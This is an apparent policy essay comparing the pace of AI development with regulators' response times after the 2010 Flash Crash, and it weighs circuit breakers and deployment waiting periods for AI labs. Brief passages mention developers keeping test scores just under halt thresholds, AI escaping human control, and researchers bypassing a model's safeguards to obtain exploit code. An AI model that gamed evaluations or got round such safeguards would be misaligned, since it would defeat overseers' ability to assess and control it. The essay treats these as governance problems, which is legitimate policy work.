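Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their findings were inconclusive, and the data end before AI agents did much of the work.

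Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's results rule out the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, which holds that extra labour makes little difference unless compute also grows faster. Anthropic has roughly doubled its speed, and Davidson assumes that its compute growth did not accelerate. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic gave its researchers more compute as AI made them more productive, the doubling is weaker evidence against the argument, because labour and compute may have grown together.

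*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson still considers later compute bottlenecks plausible and an intelligence explosion far from inevitable. He points out that some better algorithms may emerge only in larger training runs, so progress could slow if developers could not keep scaling up training.

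### What overseers should plan for

Overseers should plan for AI development to move 2 to 3 times as fast over the next two years as it did before October 2025. METR's central judgement is that Anthropic is already moving at twice the earlier pace, and METR says that three times would not surprise it. Three is also the top of Davidson's range for the speedup from automating AI research, even if progress does not keep accelerating.

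The pooled estimate of 1.4 could be right, but planning around it would be risky. A single developer can make a rule's assumptions obsolete, so the fastest developer matters more than the average. Recent forecasts have also been too low. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic published its own estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR reported 1.9.

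The table shows how these factors affect a rule that takes a year to write. It assumes that the rule's relevance depends only on AI progress and would have lasted three years at the old pace.

| Acceleration factor | Time until the rule's assumptions fail | Useful life of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | About 26 months | About 14 months |
| 2 | 18 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 12 months | None |

If the factor is 2 for the first year and 3 after that, the assumptions fail after 16 months and the rule is useful for only four months. An overseer who plans for a factor of 3 when the actual factor is 1.4 will review thresholds more often than necessary, which takes some staff time and annoys developers. The opposite mistake could leave a rule obsolete on the day it takes effect.

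A self-sustaining acceleration would be much harder to plan for, because the speed-up would keep growing while officials were still drafting rules. Only measures already in force, or ready to take effect automatically, would arrive in time. In Cotra's naive extrapolation, AI reaches superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation suggests that the acceleration had not become self-sustaining by September, but the margin is too small and uncertain to rely on.

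## How long regulators take to respond

The one-year rule in the last example was an assumption. Actual responses to the Flash Crash took from five weeks to ten years. American stock exchanges were ready to pause trading in individual shares within 36 days, but brokers did not have to start reporting to a new market-wide audit trail until June 2020.

### What followed the Flash Crash

The table counts days from 6 May 2010.

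| Date | What happened | Days after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2010 | SEC and CFTC staffs publish preliminary findings | 12 |
| 10 June 2010 | SEC approves the first pauses for single shares | 35 |
| 10 September 2010 | SEC extends the pauses to more shares | 127 |
| 30 September 2010 | The two staffs finish their joint report | 147 |
| 3 November 2010 | SEC adopts the Market Access Rule | 181 |
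| 1 May 2012 | European guidelines on automated trading take effect | 726 |
| 31 May 2012 | SEC approves limit up–limit down | 756 |
| 8 April 2013 | Limit up–limit down starts | 1,068 |
| 15 May 2013 | German law on high-frequency trading takes effect | 1,105 |
| 19 November 2014 | SEC adopts Regulation SCI | 1,658 |
| 21 April 2015 | British police arrest the trader Navinder Sarao | 1,811 |
| 3 January 2018 | MiFID II applies across the European Union | 2,799 |
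| 22 June 2020 | Large brokers must report to the Consolidated Audit Trail | 3,700 |

The first pauses came quickly partly because the exchanges and FINRA wrote the rules themselves. After the crash, Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, called their leaders to a meeting. They proposed pausing trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. The SEC (2010) approved this on 10 June and expected the pauses to begin as early as the next day. It had asked for public comments first, and Investment Executive reported that the comment period closed only a week before the vote. The process took five weeks even with public consultation, which people often blame for slow rules.

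The SEC also limited the first version to shares in the S&P 500 index and set it to expire on 10 December. In September, the SEC extended it to the Russell 1000, a broader index of large companies, and to some exchange-traded funds. By June 2011 it covered nearly every share on an American exchange.

This approach let the SEC act before it knew what had gone wrong. It approved the pauses sixteen weeks before the two agencies' staffs finished their joint report. The heads of both agencies later said in an SEC statement that the report confirmed the importance of several steps they had already taken. So the four steps of a response (detecting, deciding, writing rules and enforcing them) don't have to happen in order. A regulator can start with a crude safeguard if the safeguard is easy to change later.

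### Why some measures took weeks and others took years

The table suggests that response time depended on what each measure required. Exchanges adopted measures within weeks when they could use their existing systems, while measures that needed new data, shared costs or new legal authority took years. Several of the cases test this explanation and mostly support it.

Limit up–limit down is a good test because the same exchanges and FINRA proposed it to the same regulator. It replaced the first pauses with a block on trades outside a moving band around each share's recent average price. FINRA first proposed it in April 2011, according to Posner's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*, and the SEC did not approve it until the end of May 2012. The exchanges were supposed to start in February 2013, but WatersTechnology's *BATS Document Suggests LULD Delay* reports that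 a securities industry trade association warned the technology would not be ready. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* gives 8 April as the new date for the first phase.

That is about two years from proposal to operation, compared with five weeks for the pauses. The new systems explain part of the difference. The pauses probably explain some of it too, because a tolerable safeguard was already working and nobody had to hurry to introduce a better one.

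Europe is an even closer comparison, because it dealt with much the same subject by three legal routes. The quickest was a set of guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, meant to clarify what existing law required of trading platforms and investment firms. ESMA asked for comments in July 2011 and published its *Guidelines on systems and controls in an automated trading environment* (2011) in December. They were due to take effect by 1 May 2012, according to The TRADE's *ESMA automated trading guidelines to take force in May*, a little over nine months after the consultation began.

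New legislation took far longer. The European Commission proposed MiFID II in October 2011, and the text reproduced by Mondo Visione promised new safeguards for algorithmic and high-frequency trading. The law did not apply until January 2018. According to Mondo Visione's *European Commission Extends By One Year The Application Date* (2016), firms and national regulators needed an extra year because of what the Commission called exceptional technical challenges. MiFID II was a very large law that also covered derivatives and small companies' access to capital, so its algorithmic trading rules could not take effect until the rest was ready.

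Germany's own law on high-frequency trading took effect in May 2013, more than four and a half years before similar EU rules did. Cleary Gottlieb's *Germany Adopts New Prudential Rules for High-Frequency Trading* (2013) describes the law as partly pre-empting the European one, and BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, says the German provisions drew largely on the draft of MiFID II. Needing new legal authority does cause delay, but the delay also depends on how many governments have to agree and how much else is in the bill.

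The Market Access Rule is only an apparent exception, because the SEC proposed it on 19 January 2010, more than three months before the crash. The rule requires brokers to have risk controls in place before they let customers trade directly on an exchange. The SEC adopted it within six months of the crash, even though many brokers would have to build new controls. Cadwalader's *The SEC Publishes Final Rule Regulating Access to Securities Markets* gives the original compliance date as 14 July 2011, about eighteen months after the proposal.

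Nasdaq's earlier version of the Market Access Rule was not much faster. It received accelerated approval in January 2010, but Nasdaq had postponed its start to January 2011. An exchange can change its own rules quickly unless its members first have to build something. The Market Access Rule came quickly after the crash because officials had already drafted it, and Winter and Bullock recommend the same preparation for AI.

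Regulation SCI, which sets requirements for the computer systems of exchanges and other important parts of the market, is harder to explain this way. The SEC could act under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, so it did not need a new statute. It also had an existing voluntary policy to build on, which the regulation made compulsory and extended to more kinds of firm, according to Davis Polk's *SEC Adopts Regulation SCI to Strengthen Securities Market Infrastructure*. Even so, the SEC (2014) took four and a half years after the crash to adopt the regulation.

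Measuring the delay from the crash may be unfair, because Bracewell's *SEC Adopts Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* says the SEC proposed the regulation in response to several events. Even so, legal authority alone does not make a regulator fast. Making a voluntary practice mandatory can take years, so some officials who hope to make voluntary AI commitments binding later may face a similar delay.

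The Consolidated Audit Trail was the slowest measure of all, and most of the delay came after the SEC had made its rule. The dates in IFLR's *PRIMER* divide the ten years into three stages:

- From the crash to the SEC's rule, in July 2012, took 26 months.
- From the rule to the SEC's approval of a detailed plan, in November 2016, took 52 months.
- From the plan to the first compulsory reports from brokers, in June 2020, took 43 months.

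The pandemic accounts for only the last few months of the delay. CAT LLC (2020), the company the exchanges and FINRA set up to run the system, opened it to brokers in April 2020, and the SEC let them report later because of Covid. More than 1,000 were reporting by 23 June, according to CAT LLC. The timetable the SEC (2020) published that April set July 2022 for full reporting on customers and accounts, more than twelve years after the crash. Measuring the regulators' response only up to the date they made the rule would understate its length by eight to ten years.

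The table also leaves out rules that regulators proposed but never adopted, so it makes regulators look somewhat faster than they were. The CFTC, for example, proposed licensing algorithmic traders and imposing controls on the people who used trading programs and even on programmers. According to former commissioner Dan Berkovitz, whose account appears in Norm Ai's *Lessons Learned from Financial Services Regulation for the Era of Advanced AI*, the agency dropped this plan in favor of principles that leave exchanges and intermediaries responsible for orderly markets.

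The original explanation needs one change. How quickly a measure took effect depended mainly on how much other people had to build or agree on before the rule could work. The need for new legal authority was only one possible cause of delay.

### Five years to an arrest

Regulators also take time to enforce rules. In 2015, the CFTC filed a complaint against Navinder Sarao, who traded S&P 500 futures from London. According to the complaint (CFTC, 2015), he modified an ordinary trading program in June 2009 so that it could place several very large sell orders at once. The program kept moving the orders to stay a few steps away from the best price, so other traders could see them but were unlikely to trade with them. It eventually cancelled nearly all of them. Placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead other traders, is called spoofing. Sarao could then buy at prices that his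 false orders had pushed down.

The CFTC alleged that Sarao's program ran continuously for more than two hours just before prices collapsed on 6 May 2010, and that its orders, worth close to $200 million, put downward pressure on the price. Nobody has shown how much this contributed to the crash. The joint report had already attributed the crash to the mutual fund's very large sale, and the CFTC claimed only that Sarao had added to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders.

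British police arrested Navinder Sarao nearly five years after the 2010 flash crash. By then, according to the CFTC, he had used his trading program on more than 400 trading days and was still manipulating prices that month. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he admitted making at least $12.8 million from the scheme. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention; he had already spent four months in jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the light sentence to his "extraordinary cooperation".

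Finding Sarao and building a case took most of the time before his arrest. Prosecutors filed their criminal complaint in February 2015, 1,742 days after the crash, and the arrest came ten weeks later. Investigators were fairly naive about electronic markets at the time, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. Sarao taught them to recognise spoofing in the records, and the government used what it learned to reprogram its detection software. Prosecutors have since charged more than a dozen other people.

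The first case of a new kind can be very slow, but later ones can be faster if the offence stays much the same, as spoofing did. An AI developer that broke a rule on internal deployment in 2026 might not face a penalty until 2031. The penalty could still deter others, because companies last longer than their models. But by then the company would have replaced the model many times, and what investigators had learned about it might no longer help them with the current one.

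### The timetable for AI laws

No single event prompted the AI measures, so this table counts from each one's formal proposal instead. For the Illinois audits and the White House Accord, it counts from signing.

| Measure | Clock starts | Takes effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord: outside auditors and safety teams | September 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 3 months |
| White House Accord: minimum internal standards | September 2026 | 31 January 2027 | 4 months |
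| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months |
| Illinois: annual independent audits | July 2026 | 2028 | At least 17 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021 | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses such as hiring | April 2021 | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI inside regulated products | April 2021 | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

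The order is much the same as it was in markets. The Accord comes first because six companies agreed to steps largely within their own control, and no legislature had to vote. It is also the weakest measure in the table because the companies only promised to meet its deadlines, whereas the 2010 pauses were in SEC-approved rules that American exchanges had to follow.

SB 53 was quick for a law, though it took effect about 23 months after California's debate on the subject began with the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024. The law also requires things that companies can produce themselves. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that it relies on developers, who have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the companies'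 claims.

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but parts of it are not yet working. Ziosi and colleagues list questions that California still has to answer, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They also say the state needs more capacity to evaluate AI. There was a similar delay between the audit trail rule and a system that met its requirements, although California's delay should be much shorter.

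Illinois will require developers to hire independent auditors, but few people can yet audit a frontier developer, which is probably a good reason to wait until 2028. Measures in finance were also slow when they required new systems of this kind. SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Copying a law does not remove this delay, because it saves only the time legislators would have spent on drafting.

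MiFID II took a little over six years from proposal to application, and the AI Act's first high-risk duties will have taken a little over six and a half. The EU postponed both start dates, for MiFID II because data systems were not ready, and for the AI Act largely because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. Two laws are a small sample, but the EU apparently needs six or seven years for a large law on a new technology, however fast the technology is moving.

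Berkovitz notes that the main American laws on financial markets followed crises, because there is little political will before one. The AI laws are a partial exception, since legislators passed them before any AI disaster on that scale. But acting early may make it harder to know what a law should prevent. After the flash crash of May 2010, everybody could see what the first rule had to prevent. AI lawmakers face something closer to Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is easiest to control before its harms are known. Ziosi and colleagues explain that SB 53 is supposed to ease this problem by producing evidence for later, better rules, so the wait for those rules has barely begun.

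### What two years of delay would mean

A delay of two years covers more change when AI is progressing faster. A response lag of *L* years at an acceleration factor of *a* spans *a* × *L* years of progress at the earlier pace. With a lag of two years and METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic:

1.9 × 2 = 3.8

If a rule proposed today took effect in December 2028, AI would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in 3.8 years. This is an illustration, not a forecast. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 would put the figure between 2.6 and 6 years.

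Now suppose the factor doubles every year. It starts at 1.9, reaches 3.8 after one year and 7.6 after two. Multiplying 1.9 by 2 would then be too low, because the factor is higher than 1.9 for the whole period after the start. The total is the area under the curve:

1. After *t* years the factor is 1.9 × 2^*t*.
2. Adding this up continuously from 0 to *L* gives 1.9 × (2^*L* − 1) ÷ ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.693.
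3. For *L* = 2, that is 1.9 × 3 ÷ 0.693, or about 8.2 years.

About 2.7 of the 8.2 fall in the first year and 5.5 in the second. Cutting the lag from two years to one would avoid two-thirds of the change that happens during it, compared with half under a constant factor. A quick government response therefore matters more if AI progress keeps accelerating.

Doubling every year is a strong assumption that METR's data do not establish. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year is more extreme, and if it held, a rule that took two years would come too late to be useful.

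The EU postponed the AI Act's first duties for high-risk systems by sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027. If AI progress stayed 1.9 times as fast as before, those sixteen months would contain about thirty months of progress at the earlier pace. If another EU law took as long to take effect as those duties, that period would contain more than twelve years of progress at the earlier pace.

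### Whether late rules still fit

The long delays in regulating markets may have done little damage. Exchanges had a crude safeguard within weeks and kept it until they had a better one. The later rules were still relevant when they arrived, because limit up–limit down depends on how far a share's price moves, and sudden moves were the same problem in 2013 as in 2010. Some of the technology also seems to have changed little, since the CFTC accused Sarao of using the same program for over five years.

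In *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, Alessio Azzutti, who teaches law and technology at the University of Glasgow, divides AI in trading into three generations: methods from before machine learning, the first machine-learning systems, and today's deep learning. He compares their dates with those of European financial laws and finds that regulation has always trailed the technology, and that the gap appears to be widest now, about a decade after the last major reform. He also considers MiFID II's requirements for algorithmic trading less thorough than those the AI Act sets for high-risk systems.

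Azzutti concedes that the timeline is somewhat simplistic. It also shows only that the rules came late, and a late rule can still work. His stronger point is that in the newest systems it can be hard to say whether any person intended to manipulate a market. The law on spoofing depends on intent, because the offence is placing orders one means to cancel. If a program learned to spoof without anyone asking it to, that law would be hard to apply.

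These two accounts are compatible. Trading methods kept changing, but most rules covered prices, orders and brokers' duties, which changed much less. Rules that depended on something that did change, such as the presence of human intention, began to fail. The delay also did harm. Most smaller companies' shares had no trading pauses for thirteen months, and Sarao kept making money from false orders for years after the crash.

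Lawmakers can write AI rules about things that change slowly, such as a duty to name the person who approved an internal deployment. The first draft of the EU's AI Act went out of date before legislators passed it. The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations because such models had become the most important part of the subject.

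A broad standard can also last longer than a detailed one. The Market Access Rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to manage a broker's risks. The law firm Cadwalader warned its clients that the SEC could use examinations and enforcement to greatly expand what it considered reasonable. The same discretion lets the SEC raise its expectations as trading gets faster, without writing a new rule. However, firms cannot be sure in advance what the law requires, and the SEC's staff must know enough to judge what is reasonable.

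AI overseers have no equivalent of the five-week pause, a crude but binding safeguard that holds while they work on something better. None of the measures in the AI table limits how a developer uses AI to build its successor, and Ziosi and colleagues say that California has yet to respond to that problem. Even detecting the faster progress took a long time. METR published its assessment in November 2026, about thirteen months after the start of the period in which it found the speedup. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic had by then made progress that would previously have taken about two years.

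## Whether automatic halts can buy time

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading automatically when a price moves by more than a set amount. Nobody has to work out what went wrong or get permission first, so a slow institution can respond within seconds. A similar halt in AI research would hold back a new model while overseers examined it. Market halts have worked fairly well against sudden price falls, but they depend on conditions that AI research mostly lacks.

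### How market halts work

The exchange operator CME's Stop Logic system triggered the futures pause of 6 May 2010. Many traders leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. In a fast market, one stop order can push the price down far enough to set off the next. Stop Logic checks whether such a chain would move the price too far and, if so, briefly stops matching buyers with sellers.

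Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the five-second pause. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with bringing buyers back and starting the rally. But the mutual fund's program kept selling until 2:51 p.m., when the price was already rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

The pause gave buyers a chance to return, which was apparently enough to stop the fall, even though it did not remove the cause or give anyone time to understand it. A single episode cannot prove that the price would have kept falling without the pause, and CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing fits CME's explanation well.

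Limit up–limit down, the later rule for single shares, pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of its band. Take a large company's share that has averaged $100 over the previous five minutes. For most of the trading day, the rule works like this:

1. The band is 5% either side of the average, so the share can trade only between $95 and $105.
2. If sellers push the lowest asking price down to $95, a 15-second clock starts. Trades at $95 can still go through, but trades at $94 cannot.
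3. If buyers accept those offers within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, trading carries on.
4. Otherwise, trading in the share stops for five minutes on every exchange. It restarts with an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and matches them at a single price.

The rule stops a sudden plunge to a penny. But the band moves with the average, so a share could lose 3% every five minutes for an hour, or about 30% in all, without a pause.

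Market-wide halts stop trading in all American shares at once. An SEC order sets three thresholds, which exchanges measure from the S&P 500 index's closing level the day before. If the index closed at 6,000, they would be:

| Fall from previous close | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | 5,220 | Trading stops for 15 minutes, with the same exception |
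| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

Each type of 15-minute halt can happen only once a day. An earlier version of the rule used the Dow Jones index and did not stop trading during the Flash Crash. The stock exchange IEX (2020) recalls a consensus that a halt would have been better. The revised rule has tighter thresholds, and the switch to the S&P 500 made it easier to coordinate halts in shares and futures.

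### The record of market halts

On 24 August 2015, American share prices fell sharply at the opening and limit up–limit down paused trading 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that only 220 of the pauses were in ordinary shares and similar securities. The other 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Those products averaged more than three pauses each, although 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

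A fund of this kind normally trades close to the value of its basket because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, other safeguards had delayed the opening of many shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Traders could not tell what the baskets were worth or easily trade the shares in them, so fund prices fell much further than the shares did. Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, said that some funds appeared to have traded well below the value of their assets, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* (2015).

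The pauses then made recovery harder. Eric Noll, who ran the brokerage Convergex, told an SEC committee that market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, often stayed out of the auctions that reopened trading. With few buyers, a fund could reopen at a bad price and soon pause again. SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* records his view that the halts did not provide the stability they should have. Missing share prices cannot explain all of the volatility, though, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, and all of Nasdaq's shares had opened on time.

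The prospect of a halt may even cause some of the selling the halt is supposed to stop, a pattern economists call the magnet effect. Someone who might need to sell today knows a halt would leave them stuck with their shares, so they sell early. That pushes the price closer to the threshold and gives others the same reason to hurry.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model in which investors differ in how much of the stock market they want to hold. Because nobody can adjust their holdings during a halt, however bad the news gets, investors with large holdings cut back as the market approaches the threshold that triggers one, and they have to accept a lower price to find buyers. In the model, a circuit breaker lowers share prices, makes them more volatile and raises the chance that the market reaches the threshold.

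China's experience in January 2016 looks a lot like this. Under a new rule, a 5% fall in the country's main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day. Because the thresholds were so close together, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell before the second. However, Chinese shares were already weak, and nobody knows how far they would have fallen without the rule.

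The American market-wide halts did better in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Trading stopped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, each time after the S&P 500 fell 7%. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* notes that the previous market-wide halt was in October 1997. The index did not go on to reach the 13% threshold on any of the four days.

The World Federation of Exchanges studied detailed trading records from those days and found that, on average, returns steadied and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. Traders also tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of the magnet effect. The federation represents exchanges, which run the halts, so it is not neutral. But its evidence comes from actual trading, while the case for the magnet effect in American market-wide halts is mainly theoretical.

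The difference between China and the United States may be largely due to how the halts were designed. When American traders came back after the first halt, the market could fall another six percentage points before the next one, which they knew would last only 15 minutes. In China, the second halt lasted until the next day. The American halts did not end the wider decline, which continued until 23 March, but they did not obviously make it worse.

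The market-wide trading halts of March 2020 also worked before anyone had studied them closely. The SEC asked the exchanges and FINRA for a review only in September 2020, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The group submitted it in March 2021, a year after the halts.

### What a halt needs, and what AI research has

A market halt works best when it has these features:

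- Everyone can see the price that triggers it.
- Someone operates the market and can switch it off.
- The halt covers every place where people could trade instead.
- It is short, and everyone knows when it will end.
- Exchanges can undo some of the damage.

An exchange can verify for itself that the market has fallen 7% because it calculates prices from trades on its own system. AI research has no comparable measure. The developer runs most of the tests, decides how to score them and declares whether its model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic does with its threshold for dramatic acceleration. A company that could lose months of work to a halt has a reason to interpret an unclear result in its own favour.

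Developers might also rush to act before a halt, as nervous traders do. A developer that expected its next model to trigger a halt could try to get as much research as possible out of its current ones first. It could also keep test scores just below the threshold, though traders in a large market cannot easily control a price this way.

Making danger itself the trigger would be harder still. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. The halt would also come too late for some risks. Thieves could steal a company's research discoveries and use them to cause harm even if the company never built a dangerous model.

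A government that orders a halt also has to rely on the AI developer to carry it out, because the developer operates the computers on which its models do research. An exchange, by contrast, can stop trading itself by refusing to match orders, whatever the traders want. A cloud company that rents computers to the developer could cut off its access, but that would probably stop the developer's service to customers as well.

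Market halts have not always covered every place where trading happens. In 2010 the futures market paused while shares continued to trade on other exchanges, some of them at a penny. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* says that the March 2020 halts worked well but that the coordinated rules do not apply outside regular trading hours. Optiver, a trading firm, worries that prices of closely related investments can diverge when one market halts and another stays open. An AI halt that applied only in one country or to one company would leave much larger gaps. Researchers elsewhere would continue working and might overtake the developer that had stopped.

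The length of a halt is a harder problem. A 15-minute trading halt costs traders little, and the market only needs buyers to return. An AI model's problems don't resolve themselves while it sits unused, and overseers may need weeks or months to examine it. A halt that long is expensive, so the developer will press for exceptions and may lobby to end it early. A fixed waiting period at least has a known end, unlike a halt that lasts until research has made a practice safe.

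After the Flash Crash, the exchanges could cancel the worst trades. A developer can withdraw a model, but it cannot make its researchers forget what the model discovered, and nobody can recall weights that have leaked. Unlike a market halt, which can wait until something has started to go wrong, an AI halt therefore has to come before the model does the work.

AI research does badly on all five counts, and worst on the trigger and on undoing damage. A waiting period partly avoids both problems. It starts whenever a developer finishes a significantly more capable model, so nobody has to show that the model is dangerous. It also comes before the model has helped with any research.

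### How much time a waiting period buys

Suppose a developer takes 90 days to build a model, and AI cuts that to 30. A rule then makes each new model wait 60 days before it may help build the next. If the developer waits and then spends 30 days building, the time from one model to the next is back to what it was before:

60 + 30 = 90 days

If AI later cut the building time to 10 days, the cycle would still take 70. On this reasoning, the wait guarantees overseers at least 60 days with each model, however fast AI development gets.

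The calculation assumes that nobody works on the next model during the wait, which is unrealistic. Even without AI, the developer's staff could start straight away at the old pace. In 60 days they would finish two-thirds of a 90-day job, and the new model could then help them do the rest in 10 days:

60 + (⅓ × 30) = 70 days

The developer could also use its older models, whose waiting periods were over. Suppose they helped it build the next model in 45 days. The 60-day wait would then have lengthened a 30-day cycle by only 15 days. Overseers would lose their protected interval, because they would have a second model to examine 15 days before the first model's wait ended.

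The wait would still slow research somewhat, because the AI doing the research would always be at least 60 days old. Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day wait to delay superintelligence by only about four months, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the newest. They estimate that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

Lifland estimates the effect on earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. The two analyses use the same group's model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm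 each other.

Critics of Anthropic's 14-day wait may therefore have overestimated how much time it would buy. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before AI escapes human control, and multiplies six by 14 to get 84 days, which he considers far too little. But his calculation assumes that research stops completely during each wait. Gould and Bostock's estimate, which allows research to continue, is less than half as long.

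A longer wait would do more, because the models in use would be further behind the newest one. Lifland recommends going beyond 90 days. The rule could also restrict all AI help with research during the wait, including help from older models, but developers are much less likely to accept such a broad limit on research.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period before developers can use a new model internally. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Under this proposal, a developer would send an auditor a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, and the wait would start that day. Until it ended, staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would initially last 10 days and might later rise to 90.

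The fingerprint gives the auditor a firm starting date and a way to check which model the developer is using. The developer would still judge whether a model was capable enough for the rule to apply, and would face a penalty for getting this wrong. Each new model would be compared with the last one to complete its wait, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger the rule. The market-wide halts similarly measure from a fixed point, the previous close, whereas a price band that follows the price down can miss a gradual fall.

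The proposal also has an emergency exception. If a harmful AI model were already causing damage, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with it. The exception is sensible, but someone would have to decide quickly what counted as an emergency, and a developer under pressure would have good reason to claim there was one.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the clock only when a developer releases the model to the public. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarises his argument that if a company isn't confident enough to let the public use a model, it certainly shouldn't use that model to build a more powerful one. The rule would then depend on a date that anyone can check. But it could encourage a company to release a model too early, and it would be unclear when the clock had started for a model that only selected customers could use.

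A halt can be useful even if it hardly slows AI down. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. But The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January. The value of such a halt depends mainly on what people do during it, and a law that only required developers to wait would not guarantee that they made use of the time.

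### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The nearest thing to an emergency halt in AI so far is the US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both.

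The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers.

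The government acted quickly and Anthropic complied, which shows that someone can stop a widely used model within hours. In other respects, the order was very different from a circuit breaker:

| | Market-wide halt | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A published fall in a public index | The government's judgement of risk, with no published threshold |
| Coverage | All American stock exchanges | Two models from one company |
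| Duration | 15 minutes, known in advance | 18 days, unknown in advance |
| Restart | Automatic | After talks, new safeguards and a letter from the government |

The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could write the same code.

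Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were right, the order stopped one source of the capability and left the others available. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he placed responsibility for such assessments with CAISI, the government's testing centre. He also said no other department had to approve the letter. That made the order faster to issue but removed a chance for someone to ask whether other models could do the same.

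The legal basis was improvised as well. The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company needs a licence for certain exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but covered foreign nationals from every country. It also questions whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, since the user receives the model's answers, not the model itself. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. A court could block the government from using this method again.

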